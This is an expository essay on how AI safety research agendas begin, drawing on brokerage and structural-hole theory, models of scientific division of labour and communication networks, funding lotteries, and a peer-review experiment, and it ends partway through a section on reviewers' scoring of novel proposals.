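# Brokers and gatekeepers in AI safety research: who decides which agendas get started

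## How an AI safety research agenda gets started

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes both mathematical and philosophical work on systems that nobody has built yet and experiments on models that companies sell today. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the research into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced the document after a meeting that Singapore organised.

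Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that includes any project meant to reduce harm from AI. They observe that people in the field often talk as if it covered only catastrophes from future systems, which marginalises work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The definition affects who works together, which ideas are taken seriously and which projects get funded. A funder that supports work on preventing catastrophes has little reason to read an application about biased hiring software. Most of the field's philanthropic funders and training programmes focus on catastrophic risks.

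A research agenda is a problem and a way of attacking it that several people pursue over years. Three examples:

- Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems when people cannot directly check the output, as *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025) defines it. One proposal is to have two systems debate in front of a human judge.
- Pragmatic interpretability, in the description that Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives, uses lightweight tools for looking inside a model to solve specific safety problems, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model.
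- Agent foundations uses mathematics to ask what a goal-directed agent is and how it would reason.

Agendas differ in how clearly anyone started them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series of surveys, covers about 70. According to its *Methodology*, an agenda may be united by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The very coherent Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic is at one end of its range, and "iterative alignment", an enormous and leaderless body of work, is at the other. An agenda with a founder had a first mentor and a first grant, and somebody could have refused either. A leaderless one may have grown out of hundreds of small choices, with no single refusal able to stop it.

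### From an idea to a working agenda

Suppose a newcomer to AI safety is a mathematical ecologist who knows nobody in the field. She has spent ten years studying the statistical signs that precede a fishery's collapse. She suspects that large groups of AI agents (systems that act on their own) will collapse in similar ways when they trade and negotiate with one another, and that similar signs will come first.

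A researcher with an idea for an agenda first needs a mentor who can tell her whether the idea is new and which version of it is worth a year's work. She can write to a senior researcher directly or apply to a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with established mentors. Mentors can supervise only a few people at once, and will find projects close to their own easiest to supervise.

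The ecologist next needs collaborators, but she knows no machine-learning engineers, and they know no ecologists. Sociologists use the term "structural hole" for a gap between people who would gain from contact but have none. Her mentor, the programme's staff, or whoever draws up the guest list for a workshop might bridge it.

She then needs funding. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. A philanthropic grantmaker can issue a request for proposals, which is a public call for applications on listed topics, or practise active grantmaking, in which its staff decide what should exist and recruit someone to build it. Staff are unlikely to recruit an ecologist they have never heard of, so a public call may suit her better, provided that she describes her work as monitoring groups of AI agents, a topic on the Singapore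 list, and doesn't mention fish in the title. Among smaller funders, the Long-Term Future Fund specialises in small grants to individuals and new projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses its "S-process", in which several evaluators rate applicants separately and an algorithm combines their ratings. On the platform Manifund, she would need to convince only one regrantor, a person to whom a funder has given a budget to award on their own judgement.

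She also needs computing power and models for her experiments. An AI company decides who may study the inner workings of its unreleased or closed models. Government institutes can help too. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, offers grants and computing time through a fund called the Alignment Project. But she may not need anyone's permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A model that far behind is probably good enough to simulate a market full of agents. A researcher who wants to study the newest systems depends far more on the companies.

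Finally, she uses her early results to win a larger grant and hires two people, perhaps from the programme that once accepted her. Her work becomes an agenda only at this stage, because an agenda needs several people and several years. She has also become an intermediary, since the next newcomer with an idea about fisheries will write to her.

How much these steps narrow the range of ideas depends on how much the people deciding at each step think alike. In an invented example, an idea needs approval from five people, who each approve 60% of ideas. If they judge independently, about 8% of ideas get past all five (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08), but almost any idea could be among them. If they share the same taste, 60% get through, and the other 40% have no chance with any of them.

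### Brokers and gatekeepers

The people and bodies that the ecologist met are all intermediaries between researchers and the resources they need. A broker connects people or groups that have no direct tie to each other. A gatekeeper can grant or refuse access to a resource such as a grant, a mentor or a place on a programme. Her mentor was a gatekeeper when he gave her one of his few places and a broker when he introduced her to two engineers. Other intermediaries play only one role, such as an anonymous evaluator who scores applications but introduces nobody, or a sociable colleague who has no budget but can make introductions. A researcher can get round an unhelpful broker by writing directly to the person she wants to reach, but to get round a gatekeeper she must find someone else who can grant the same resource.

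Intermediaries also differ in how much they shape what they pass on. The William T. Grant Foundation's *What Makes a Broker a Broker?*, which covers people who bring research findings to schools, orders their activities from filtering to synthesising to advocating. A grantmaker who forwards some applications and drops others is filtering. One who condenses fifty conversations with researchers into a list of fundable topics is synthesising, and a mentor who presses a funder to back a student is advocating.

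The sociologists Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez classified brokers more exactly, by group membership. When something passes from one person to another through a third, their scheme classifies the exchange by the groups the three belong to, which gives five possible patterns. *Information seeking for making evidence-informed decisions*, a study of a Canadian public health department, shows each pattern as letters joined by arrows, with a letter for each person's group and the broker in the middle.

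| Role | Pattern | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A → A → A | An interpretability researcher passes one colleague's unpublished result to another interpretability researcher. |
| Gatekeeper | B → A → A | A safety researcher hears the ecologist's idea and decides whether to bring it to the rest of the lab. |
| Representative | A → A → B | A safety researcher takes a colleague's proposal to a grantmaker. |
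| Consultant | B → A → B | A grantmaker tells one researcher about another's application and suggests that they talk. |
| Liaison | B → A → C | Singapore's officials convene a meeting at which academics put research priorities to AI companies. |

In this table, "gatekeeper" has a narrower meaning than someone who controls a resource. A grantmaker who turns down an old friend from the same circle has refused a resource but is not a gatekeeper in this sense, because no outsider is involved. The role also depends on direction. Reversing B → A → A gives A → A → B, so a safety researcher who screens an ecologist's idea for the lab is a gatekeeper, but becomes the lab's representative when passing the lab's reply back. The William T. Grant Foundation makes the same observation about schools, where one person may be a gatekeeper one day and a representative the next.

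Counting these roles in a real network requires adjusting for group size. *A Weighted and Normalized Gould–Fernandez brokerage measure* (Zádor, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) works through a case with one group of three and another of ten. If the three are grantmakers and the ten are researchers, a grantmaker can be a representative at most 20 times and a coordinator at most twice, while a researcher can be a representative up to 27 times and a coordinator up to 72 times. Raw counts would make the researchers look like frequent coordinators just because their group is larger, so the paper divides each count by its maximum.

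Brokers can also arise by chance. LibreTexts' *Brokerage* warns that dividing any connected population into groups produces them, even if the division is random. In its example, a network of organisations that exchange information, the two busiest brokers had profiles not far from what random ties would have given them. Finding that a grantmaker sits between many researchers therefore doesn't show that the grantmaker steers them.

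### Agendas that never started

If the mentor never answers and the ecologist goes back to her fisheries, there is no grant, no paper and not even a rejected application. *Methodology* acknowledges that the yearly survey tries to include early-stage work but mostly fails, capturing "legible work on legible problems". The survey has a "Graveyard" for inactive agendas, but it includes only those that were once active.

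This gap makes it very hard to say who chose a field's direction. For example, a funder might pay ten researchers to work on interpretability. All ten may have wanted to do that work, and the funder may have had no strong views. Or five may have preferred something else and changed their plans because the funder paid only for interpretability. The list of grants would show ten interpretability grants in both cases. When a few funders provide most of a field's money, its grant records look the same whether those funders set its direction or followed its best researchers.

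Political scientists met the same problem when they tried to work out who ran American towns. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man halts because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has exercised no power over him, and the gun was irrelevant. The paper also discusses the "rule of anticipated reactions": a president who sends Congress only bills it already likes will see them all pass, but this does not give the president power over Congress. By the same reasoning, a funder that lists only topics good researchers already want to pursue will receive many strong applications without steering anyone.

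Power can also work without a visible decision. Bachrach and Baratz call this nondecision-making, and take an example from a study of a small town. Its school administrators kept quiet about their grievances because they knew the town's rural values and its custom of unanimous votes, though nobody had turned them down. An ecologist who reads a funder's list of topics, finds nothing like her own and does not apply is in much the same position. Bachrach and Baratz concede that a nondecision is invisible, but argue that an investigator can still observe the grievance and the values and rules that keep people from raising it.

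Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions confuses covert control with a bias that nobody in particular directs. The distinction affects whether adding a second grantmaker would fix the problem. It would if one grantmaker is quietly discouraging an idea, but if everyone in the field has absorbed the same sense of what a serious problem looks like, the second grantmaker probably has too.

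Sociologists of science have since found ways to study some of the missing work. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for research that goes unfunded or ignored, although social movements or civil society groups often call for it. One of the article's four studies, by Joanna Kempner, draws on interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious US universities about work they had decided against. They attributed more of these decisions to unwritten rules than to formal ones. One researcher would not experiment on primates for fear of animal rights activists. Alcohol researchers avoided trials that teach alcoholics to drink in moderation because the idea was taboo. Research can therefore change direction without a change in funding, and researchers will sometimes say so if an interviewer asks. However, Kempner chose her fields to show the range of such experiences,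 and her interviews cannot show how common they are. Research also counts as undone science in this sense only if somebody notices that it is missing, which excludes an idea that only one ecologist has had.

An agenda may also be missing for two reasons unrelated to AI safety's intermediaries. The first is that modern scientific institutions may hold back unorthodox work in every field. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) that they put growing obstacles in the way of unorthodox theories. If he is right, the ecologist might have fared no better with a university department or a national research council, and it is fairer to compare AI safety's funders with those bodies than with a system without gatekeepers. The second is that the work may exist under another name. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examines research on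 minority health at the US National Institutes of Health, where project descriptions changed during award reviews in 2025 while the funding continued. Two reviewers compared 150 sampled pairs of earlier and later summaries, all from projects that had lost every term used to identify such research. In 46.7% of the pairs, they agreed that the later summary lacked or redefined research content in the earlier one. The comparison could not establish whether the research had changed or only its description. An ecologist's grant for "multi-agent monitoring" would be similarly hard to classify for anyone searching the grant records for ecology.

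### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can describe the conditions under which a few well-placed people would narrow a field, but it can't establish whether AI safety meets them. Other sciences offer something closer to an experiment. When a dominant figure dies or a funder changes its rules on a known date, researchers can compare the work before and after. It is unclear whether biology or physics is similar enough to AI safety, a small young field with unusual funders, for those findings to apply.

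Grant records show who paid for what, and when. A grant that comes before the first papers on a topic weakly suggests that the funder led, and one that comes after them weakly suggests that the funder followed, although a private conversation may have preceded both. The records usually omit refusals. Papers and co-authorship networks can reveal agendas that grew without the main funders, which would be good evidence that intermediaries matter less than people suppose, but they include only ideas that reached publication. The written procedures of funders and programmes show who can reject a proposal and whether one supporter is enough to approve it, but not how people use that discretion.

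Interviews and testimony can reveal agendas that nobody started, but they rely on people's memories and are coloured by their motives. A rejected applicant has reasons to blame the funder, and a grantmaker has reasons to believe that they just backed the best people. *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* reports 40 comments from researchers in several countries about funders steering what research can be done. Some welcomed it, but most of the researchers thought it was a problem for science. These comments show that researchers feel steered, but whether they were depends on what they would have studied with unrestricted money, which an interviewer can at least ask them.

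## What theory predicts when a few people connect researchers to resources

Sociologists have long studied what brokers, the people who stand between others, gain and contribute. Philosophers of science have studied the related question of how a community should divide its researchers among competing approaches and, more recently, what happens when a funder decides the division. Much of this theory consists of simplified models, and some of their predictions no longer hold when a single assumption changes, so their implications for AI safety depend on which assumptions fit the field.

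### Brokers who separate and brokers who join

The five brokerage roles describe which groups a broker stands between, but not what the broker wants. In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Georg Simmel described the *tertius gaudens* ("the third who rejoices"), a third party who benefits because the other two are apart. For example, a buyer can play two rival sellers off against each other, but only as long as the sellers don't share information.

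Obstfeld (2005), in *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation*, described the opposite strategy. The *tertius iungens*, or "third who joins", introduces people who have never met, or gets people who already know each other to work together. He found that people with this inclination were more involved in innovation in an engineering division of a car manufacturer. *Connecting others*, a later study of research networks, explains why the inclination might matter. Contacts in separate groups give a researcher access to varied knowledge, but turning that knowledge into an innovation is difficult.

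A grantmaker who knows both the mathematical ecologist and a team of machine-learning engineers could introduce them and let them carry on without him. If he keeps them apart instead, each side has to ask him what the other is doing, which makes his advice more valuable to both. Grantmakers usually want the research to succeed, which gives them a reason to make the introduction. But someone whose standing in the field depends on knowing everyone may be slow to make himself unnecessary, and nobody would notice, because people who have never met don't complain about not being introduced.

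### Structural holes and how to measure them

The best-known theory of what brokers gain comes from the sociologist Ronald Burt. His paper *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004) starts from the observation that opinions and habits vary less within groups than between them. It compares two invented people, James and Robert, who have seven contacts each. James's contacts all belong to one group and mostly know one another, so he tends to hear the same news from each of them. Robert's contacts come from three groups and do not know one another, so he hears of more options, hears of them earlier, and gets practice explaining one group's ideas to another.

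Burt ranks four ways Robert can use this position, from simplest to most complex. He can make each group aware of the other's interests and difficulties. He can carry a good practice from one group to the other. He can spot an analogy between groups that seem to have nothing in common, as the ecologist does when she applies the signs of a collapsing fishery to AI agents that trade. Or he can combine elements from both groups into something new.

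To measure how far someone is from Robert's position, Burt uses a score called network constraint. For a person *i*, it is

c_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here p_ij is the share of *i*'s networking time and energy that goes to contact *j*. The inner sum runs over *i*'s other contacts, each called *q*, and adds the share that reaches *j* through them, where *i* gives p_iq to *q* and *q* gives p_qj to *j*. The bracket is the proportion of *i*'s network that leads to *j*, directly or through others. Squaring it gives extra weight to heavy dependence on one contact, and the outer sum adds the squared values for all contacts. A low score means that the person's network spans many structural holes.

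A person who divides her time equally among three contacts who do not know each other has a constraint of 3 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.33, because each contact receives a third of her time directly and nothing indirectly. If all four people know each other and divide their time equally, each contact still receives a third directly, but also 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 through each of the other two. The bracket is then 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, and her constraint rises to 3 × (5/9)² ≈ 0.93.

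The formula also shows how much an introduction constrains the person who makes it. Suppose the woman with three unconnected contacts introduces two of them, who then split their time equally between her and each other. For each of those two, the bracket becomes 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2, while the third contact's stays at 1/3. Her constraint rises from 0.33 to 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/9 ≈ 0.61, and reaches 0.93 once she has introduced all three. A broker of Obstfeld's type therefore uses up the advantage that Burt describes, and has to keep meeting new people to preserve it. With ten contacts who are strangers to one another, constraint is only 0.10.

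### Do brokers have better ideas?

Burt tested the theory on the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of one of America's largest electronics companies in 2001. In an online survey, he asked them what one thing they would change to improve the supply chain, whom they discussed supply-chain matters with, and how often those people talked to one another. The survey produced 455 ideas. Two senior managers, who each ran the supply chain in a large business unit, rated the ideas from 1 to 5 on how much value they could generate if well executed, without knowing whose they were. One judge declined to rate ideas that were "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny".

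Managers with open networks did much better. The table gives constraint multiplied by 100, as Burt reports it.

| Constraint on the manager | Average rating of ideas | Ideas that both judges dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Low (11–45) | 2.4 | 14% |
| Middle (46–71) | 1.7 | 37% |
| High (72–100) | 1.5 | 43% |

The association between constraint and ratings remained after Burt controlled for rank, role, age, education, business unit and location. Senior managers' ideas were rated higher on average, but that advantage disappeared once he took their networks into account. Managers with open networks were also more likely to offer an idea and to have discussed it with a colleague. In his model, a manager with a very open network has a 68% chance of a promotion or an above-average raise in the following year, compared with 28% for a manager with a closed network.

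A survey taken at one time cannot show whether contacts in other departments gave managers good ideas or good ideas attracted the contacts. Curiosity may also produce both. The two people at the top who rated the ideas had jobs that involved coordinating across business units, so they might have favoured ideas from managers who did the same. Burt doubts that this explains the result, but concedes that only an experiment could settle the question.

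Burt's study tested the brokers' own ideas, so it doesn't show that well-connected grantmakers are good at choosing among other people's. Two judges did the choosing, and Burt did not examine whether they chose well or whether a judge with wider contacts would have chosen better. His results lend some support to active grantmaking, since a grantmaker who talks to researchers in five different groups may think of a project that none of them has considered. To assess applications, however, a grantmaker must predict which projects will succeed, including those unlike anything he has come across. A grantmaker with many contacts can learn from them what people have already tried and who does careful work, but he may also overrate researchers he talks to often or undervalue a proposal that competes with an idea of his own.

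Burt's account of creativity suggests another reason for caution. He says that an idea that is commonplace in one group can be a valuable insight in another. A high rating may mean mainly that the idea was new to the judges. This should help the ecologist, whose knowledge is routine among fisheries scientists and rare in AI safety. However, every manager in the study worked for the same company as the judges and knew its vocabulary. The ecologist spans a gap between two sciences but has no contacts among the people who will rate her proposal, so she might write something they can't understand.

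Many good ideas also went nowhere. Ten months after the survey, Burt gave the new head of supply-chain operations a list of the 100 most promising ideas and asked which of their authors had tried to win support for them. Sixteen had. Most managers had discussed their ideas with close colleagues, who already knew one another and could do little to advance them. Those who did seek support tended to have contacts in other groups. A field could lose many agendas this way without any gatekeeper refusing them.

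### How the pursuit of credit spreads researchers out

Choosing well among ideas also means deciding how many people should work on each. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) opens with phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning materials gave off. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured the phlogiston theory in the 1770s, but chemists had abandoned it by 1804. If they had all worked on whichever theory looked most promising at the time, nobody would have been developing its rival when the evidence changed. A choice that is reasonable for each scientist can therefore be bad for science as a whole.

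In a hypothetical example, four researchers can work on approach A or approach B to the same problem, and only one approach can be right. Each additional researcher raises an approach's chance of success, but by less than the one before.

| Researchers on the approach | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 55% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 35% |
| 4 | 62% | 38% |

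Researchers who only want to work on the approach most likely to be right will all choose A, which gives them a 62% chance of solving the problem. If they instead want credit, and everyone on the successful approach shares it equally, each of the four people on A can expect 62% ÷ 4 = 15.5% of the credit. One of them could expect 20% on B, so she moves. The remaining three can now expect 20% each, and none of them gains by following her, because two people on B would expect only 15% each. The group ends up with three people on A and one on B, which gives it a 60% + 20% = 80% chance of success.

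Kitcher concluded that scientists with less pure motives can do better as a group than those who seek only the truth. The forum post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* discusses the worry that people who want glory may also fake their results, and suggests that the damage fraud can do to a scientist would deter many of them.

Scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and almost none to a rival who was a week behind. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens treats reward systems as ways to distribute resources among research programmes to society's benefit. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, and under this priority rule the second discoverer gains little too. Researchers therefore have a reason to avoid a programme that will probably finish second, and to join an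 unfashionable one if they think it might win.

Both arguments assume that researchers can move between projects. Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2017), objects that this is "at best only partially true", because academic science has far more possible projects than there is money to fund, and funders decide which go ahead. In the example, a researcher who expects more credit from B cannot switch to it if the sole funder pays only for A. The chance of success then falls back to 62%.

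A funder with no prejudice against B could make this mistake by ranking applications one at a time. Each application to work on A looks better than any application to work on B, so the funder gives all four grants to A. But the fourth researcher on A adds only two percentage points, while the first on B would add twenty. A funder that considered the four grants together would put two people on each approach and reach 55% + 30% = 85%, which is better than the credit-seekers managed by themselves. However, it would need the figures in the table, which no real funder has.

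### When close communication leads a group astray

Researchers who choose their own approaches still influence one another through the results they share. Zollman (2007) simulated this influence in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, using a model that two economists had suggested. In the model, doctors know that an old drug works 50% of the time. A new drug works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better. In every round she treats 1,000 patients, sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, and adjusts her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

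Doctors learn nothing about the new drug by prescribing the old one. If they all give up on the new drug, they get no more evidence about it and stay wrong permanently. This can easily happen by chance. The new drug succeeds with an average of 501 patients in 1,000, but that number typically varies by about 16 in either direction, so the new drug looks worse than the old one in roughly 46% of batches.

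When every doctor sees every result, a few unlucky batches can discourage the whole group at once. If the doctors form a ring in which each hears only from her two neighbours, somebody is more likely to keep using the new drug until its advantage shows. Zollman found that rings reached the right answer more often than fully connected groups, but more slowly. A wheel, in which one central doctor is in contact with all the others, fell in between. The central doctor is like a grantmaker who hears from every team and passes on the news. Burt's brokers bring new ideas into a group, but a broker can also spread one team's unlucky results to everyone.

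The usual historical example is peptic ulcer disease. Bacteria are its major cause, but for decades most doctors blamed stomach acid. According to the standard account, researchers abandoned the bacterial explanation too early because of one large, widely read study, in which a gastroenterologist named Palmer found no bacteria in the human stomach. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) uses digital text analysis to re-examine whether Palmer's study was the main reason, so the case is safer to use as an illustration of the model than as evidence for it.

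Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) raise a more general objection in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They reran the simulation with a much wider range of numbers and at least 10,000 runs for each setting, and found sparse communication helps only when learning is very hard. In groups of ten with 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug's success rate was 51%, and vanished at 52.5% and above. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the full network 20.

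Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, and they mention two experiments that found some evidence of a similar effect in real people. They object that nobody knows whether real scientific communities fall in the small range where it occurs. Dense communication can also work better under other assumptions. In a related model, people occasionally try the less promising option whatever they believe, and when they do so frequently, groups do better if everyone is in contact.

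AI safety meets some of the conditions for hard learning. Many agendas have only a handful of researchers, and an agenda about systems nobody has built yet gets little evidence about whether it will work. Agendas that run experiments on current models get results quickly, so the advice to communicate less would probably just slow those researchers down. Even where learning is hard, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than ignoring good data, such as having some researchers stubbornly keep investigating an unpopular theory, or requiring stronger evidence before anyone drops one. A funder could apply the same idea by guaranteeing a small team several years of support, so that one disappointing result does not end the work.

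Such protection can also last too long. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that mechanisms that keep a community diverse can do harm when they stop it from agreeing on a successful theory. Zollman's review of the whole literature, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), calls the relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex" and draws only a few general lessons.

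### Expert selection or a lottery

If a funder cannot tell which unusual ideas are good, it might do better to pick some of them at random. Philosophers disagree about this because they disagree about how bad it is to miss a breakthrough. As Avin recounts, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended peer review, in which fellow experts judge proposals. He accepted that it would occasionally sacrifice an original project, because it kept out implausible ones. The philosopher Donald Gillies argues that losing a rare breakthrough is much worse than funding some failures, and recommends choosing at random.

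Suppose a funder has 100 applications and money for 20. The average application is worth half a unit, but experts can pick out 20 that are worth one unit each. Expert selection then produces 20 units, and a lottery produces about 10. Now suppose the pile also contains one breakthrough, which the experts always reject. A lottery funds it 20% of the time, so the lottery does better on average only if the breakthrough is worth more than about 50 units. Gillies's case is therefore strong only in fields where breakthroughs that valuable exist and experts reliably miss them.

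Avin's own simulation represents a field as a square map. Each square is a possible project, neighbouring squares are similar projects, and a square's height is the significance of what its project would discover. A 100-by-100 map has 10,000 projects and 50 scientists. Grants last two to seven years. When a scientist's grant ends, she adds the height of her square to the field's total significance and applies to work on the highest neighbouring square. New applicants appear on random squares, and about one application in five succeeds. Each run covers 50 years.

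Avin compares five ways of choosing among the applicants:

- An ideal funder sees the whole map and funds the highest projects. No real funder could do this.
- Expert selection also funds the highest projects, but only where past or present research has made the ground visible, which by default means within two squares of it.
- A lottery picks applicants at random.
- A closed shop renews everyone who already has a grant and admits nobody else.
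- A mixed method, which he calls triage, gives half the grants by expert selection on visible ground and half by lottery beyond it.

The map changes as the research proceeds. When a project is finished, the value of its square drops to zero, since nobody can discover the same thing twice. In some runs, a major discovery also lowers the value of nearby squares and raises a new hill at a random place. On large maps, the lottery and the mixed method generally beat expert selection. When only finished squares lost their value, the ideal funder did best. With all three kinds of change, the lottery and the mixed method did about as well as the ideal funder on large maps. Expert selection keeps sending people back to familiar ground as its value runs out, while new hills appear where the experts cannot see them. The lottery wastes many grants on flat ground, but some land on the new hills.

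The outcome depends heavily on how far the experts can see. Avin justifies limiting their view to two squares partly by an experiment on how real reviewers score unfamiliar proposals. On a map of 150 by 150 squares, the lottery beat expert selection when the experts could see two or three squares, but its lead becomes doubtful if they can see further. The mixed method stayed ahead of expert selection even at four or five squares, so it is the safer recommendation for a funder that doesn't know how far its experts can see.

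Several of the model's simplifications favour the lottery. All scientists are equally able, so experts gain nothing by recognising talent. Experts see a project perfectly or not at all. New hills appear at random places, which suits a method that searches at random, and Avin acknowledges that the model implicitly favours diversity in this respect. *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* remarks that a mixture should be expected to succeed, because peer review favours established topics and science also needs people to look for undiscovered ones. In *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (2018), Avin calls the models "fairly abstract (by necessity)". They still show that a funder would need to know how fast the valuable problems change and how badly its advisers judge work far from their own. In AI safety the problems probably change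 quickly, because each new generation of AI models can make some of them obsolete and create others.

A few funders have tried partial lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council began a pilot in which applications had to pass a quality check before entering a draw. Australian funding bodies opposed the idea. The Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* links the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation to a weaker version, which uses a draw only to break ties between highly rated proposals.

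Published accounts of these schemes describe the procedure but offer little evidence on whether the resulting research was better or more varied. The tie-break spares reviewers from arguing over tiny differences in score, but it could not test Avin's prediction because a proposal that they consider strange never reaches the draw. Reserving money for risky work may not help either if the same kind of reviewer decides who gets it. The Good Science Project sees no evidence so far that the existing American programmes for such research fund projects that would not have won support otherwise.

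### Several funders, several gates

A lottery gives unusual ideas a chance by removing judgement from part of the process. Several funders who judge differently can also give these ideas a chance, without removing judgement. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance with each of five funders. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, so the idea has a 67% chance of finding at least one supporter. If all five follow the same evaluator's advice, the chance stays at 20% no matter how many of them the researcher applies to.

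What counts is therefore the number of independent judgements, which may be much smaller than the number of funders.

| Independent judgements | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

If three of the five funders rely on one adviser and the other two decide on their own, the applicant has three independent chances and a 49% probability of success. Funders can also reach the same judgement without agreeing to. They may ask the same expert for a reference, read the same public criticism of an agenda, or hesitate over an applicant because another funder has already rejected them.

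A new agenda may need a mentor, a grant and access to computing power. One funder can substitute for another, but these three resources can't substitute for each other. If an idea has a 50% chance of getting each one and the decisions are independent, it gets all three 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Adding a second, independent gatekeeper for each resource, also with a 50% chance of approving, would raise the chance of getting each one to 75% and of getting all three to 42%. If the second gatekeeper always agrees with the first, the chance of getting all three stays at 12.5%.

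When gatekeepers share the same taste, more ideas get through if each idea needs every approval, as in the earlier example of five people in a row, but fewer get through if one approval is enough.

Funders can agree even when they judge proposals independently, however. Five funders who have never spoken to one another will all turn down a proposal with an obvious error in its central proof. A high chance of acceptance can also be undesirable. If each of five independent funders has a 20% chance of mistakenly accepting a worthless project, the chance that at least one accepts it is also 67%. If the project is harmless, the loss is a modest sum of money. The loss could be much greater if the research might help people misuse AI systems, because a single overconfident funder is enough to start the work.

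### The case for a well-informed central funder

Independent funders also leave gaps. If five funders each pick one of five equally good topics at random, without asking what the others are doing, any given topic has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of getting no funding. On average, the funders cover only 3.4 of the five topics, and they cover all five less than 4% of the time. Real funders probably do worse, because several will pick whichever topic is in fashion. A single funder with the same budget could cover all five topics.

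The example of four researchers choosing between A and B shows the same advantage. Competition for credit led one of them to choose the neglected approach, but only a planner who considered all four grants together would have assigned two people to it. A large funder is also well placed to notice that nobody has applied to work on something important, a gap that a lottery among applicants would not reveal.

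The company Burt studied offers some evidence that a centre can connect people who would otherwise stay apart. Among its 89 most senior supply-chain people, only 15 of 514 working relationships ran directly between different business units, even though the company rewarded managers who made such connections. Another 178 involved managers at headquarters. A message needed an average of 3.2 steps to get from one senior person to another with headquarters included, and 5.2 without it. Because the business units had built so few direct links, removing headquarters would have left them more isolated, at least for a time.

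The case depends on the funder being well-informed. On large maps in Avin's simulation, the ideal funder, who sees everything, is never clearly worse than the lottery, while expert selection with a limited view often is. A central funder will tend to know most about the topics it already supports, because those researchers send it reports and come to its meetings. It knows least about the gaps it is supposed to fill. If it wrongly rejects an idea, there is also no other funder to accept it, whereas when one of five independent funders makes that mistake, the other four can still accept the idea.

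A central funder can reduce this risk by giving part of its budget to people whose judgement differs from its own, much as Avin's mixed method awards half the grants at random. But if it picks them for having good judgement by its own standards, five evaluators may all hold nearly the same opinion.

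## Studies of gatekeepers and concentrated funding in other sciences

Avin's simulation favours lotteries partly because its experts cannot judge ideas far from what they already know. Researchers have tested whether real reviewers have the same limitation, mostly in medicine, where public agencies keep detailed records and thousands of scientists compete for the same money. A few studies of gatekeeping used random assignment or an unplanned event to identify causes, while the others report correlations.

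### How reviewers score novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real grant competition, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They worked with administrators at a US medical school to invite ideas for research on endocrine diseases, which affect the hormone system. The call drew 150 short proposals, each by a single scientist. The twelve best won $2,500 each and became the basis for a second round worth $1 million.

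The reviewers were 142 of the school's researchers, only some of whom had published on endocrine disease. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 on likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. They worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals.

In ordinary peer review, an administrator picks reviewers to suit each proposal. If specialists give low scores, they may be harsh, or the administrator may have sent them the weak proposals. In the experiment, proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so a consistent difference in scores between specialists and non-specialists must come from the reviewers.

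A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. Boudreau and colleagues compared these terms with the ones on each reviewer's own publications to measure how close the reviewer was to the proposal, then ranked all the pairs from closest to most distant. The most distant reviewers scored a proposal 1.1 points higher than the closest ones. The gap was 0.86 points after adjustment for each proposal's average score and how generously each reviewer scored overall, with a margin of error of about 0.65 either way. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that specialists notice more flaws.

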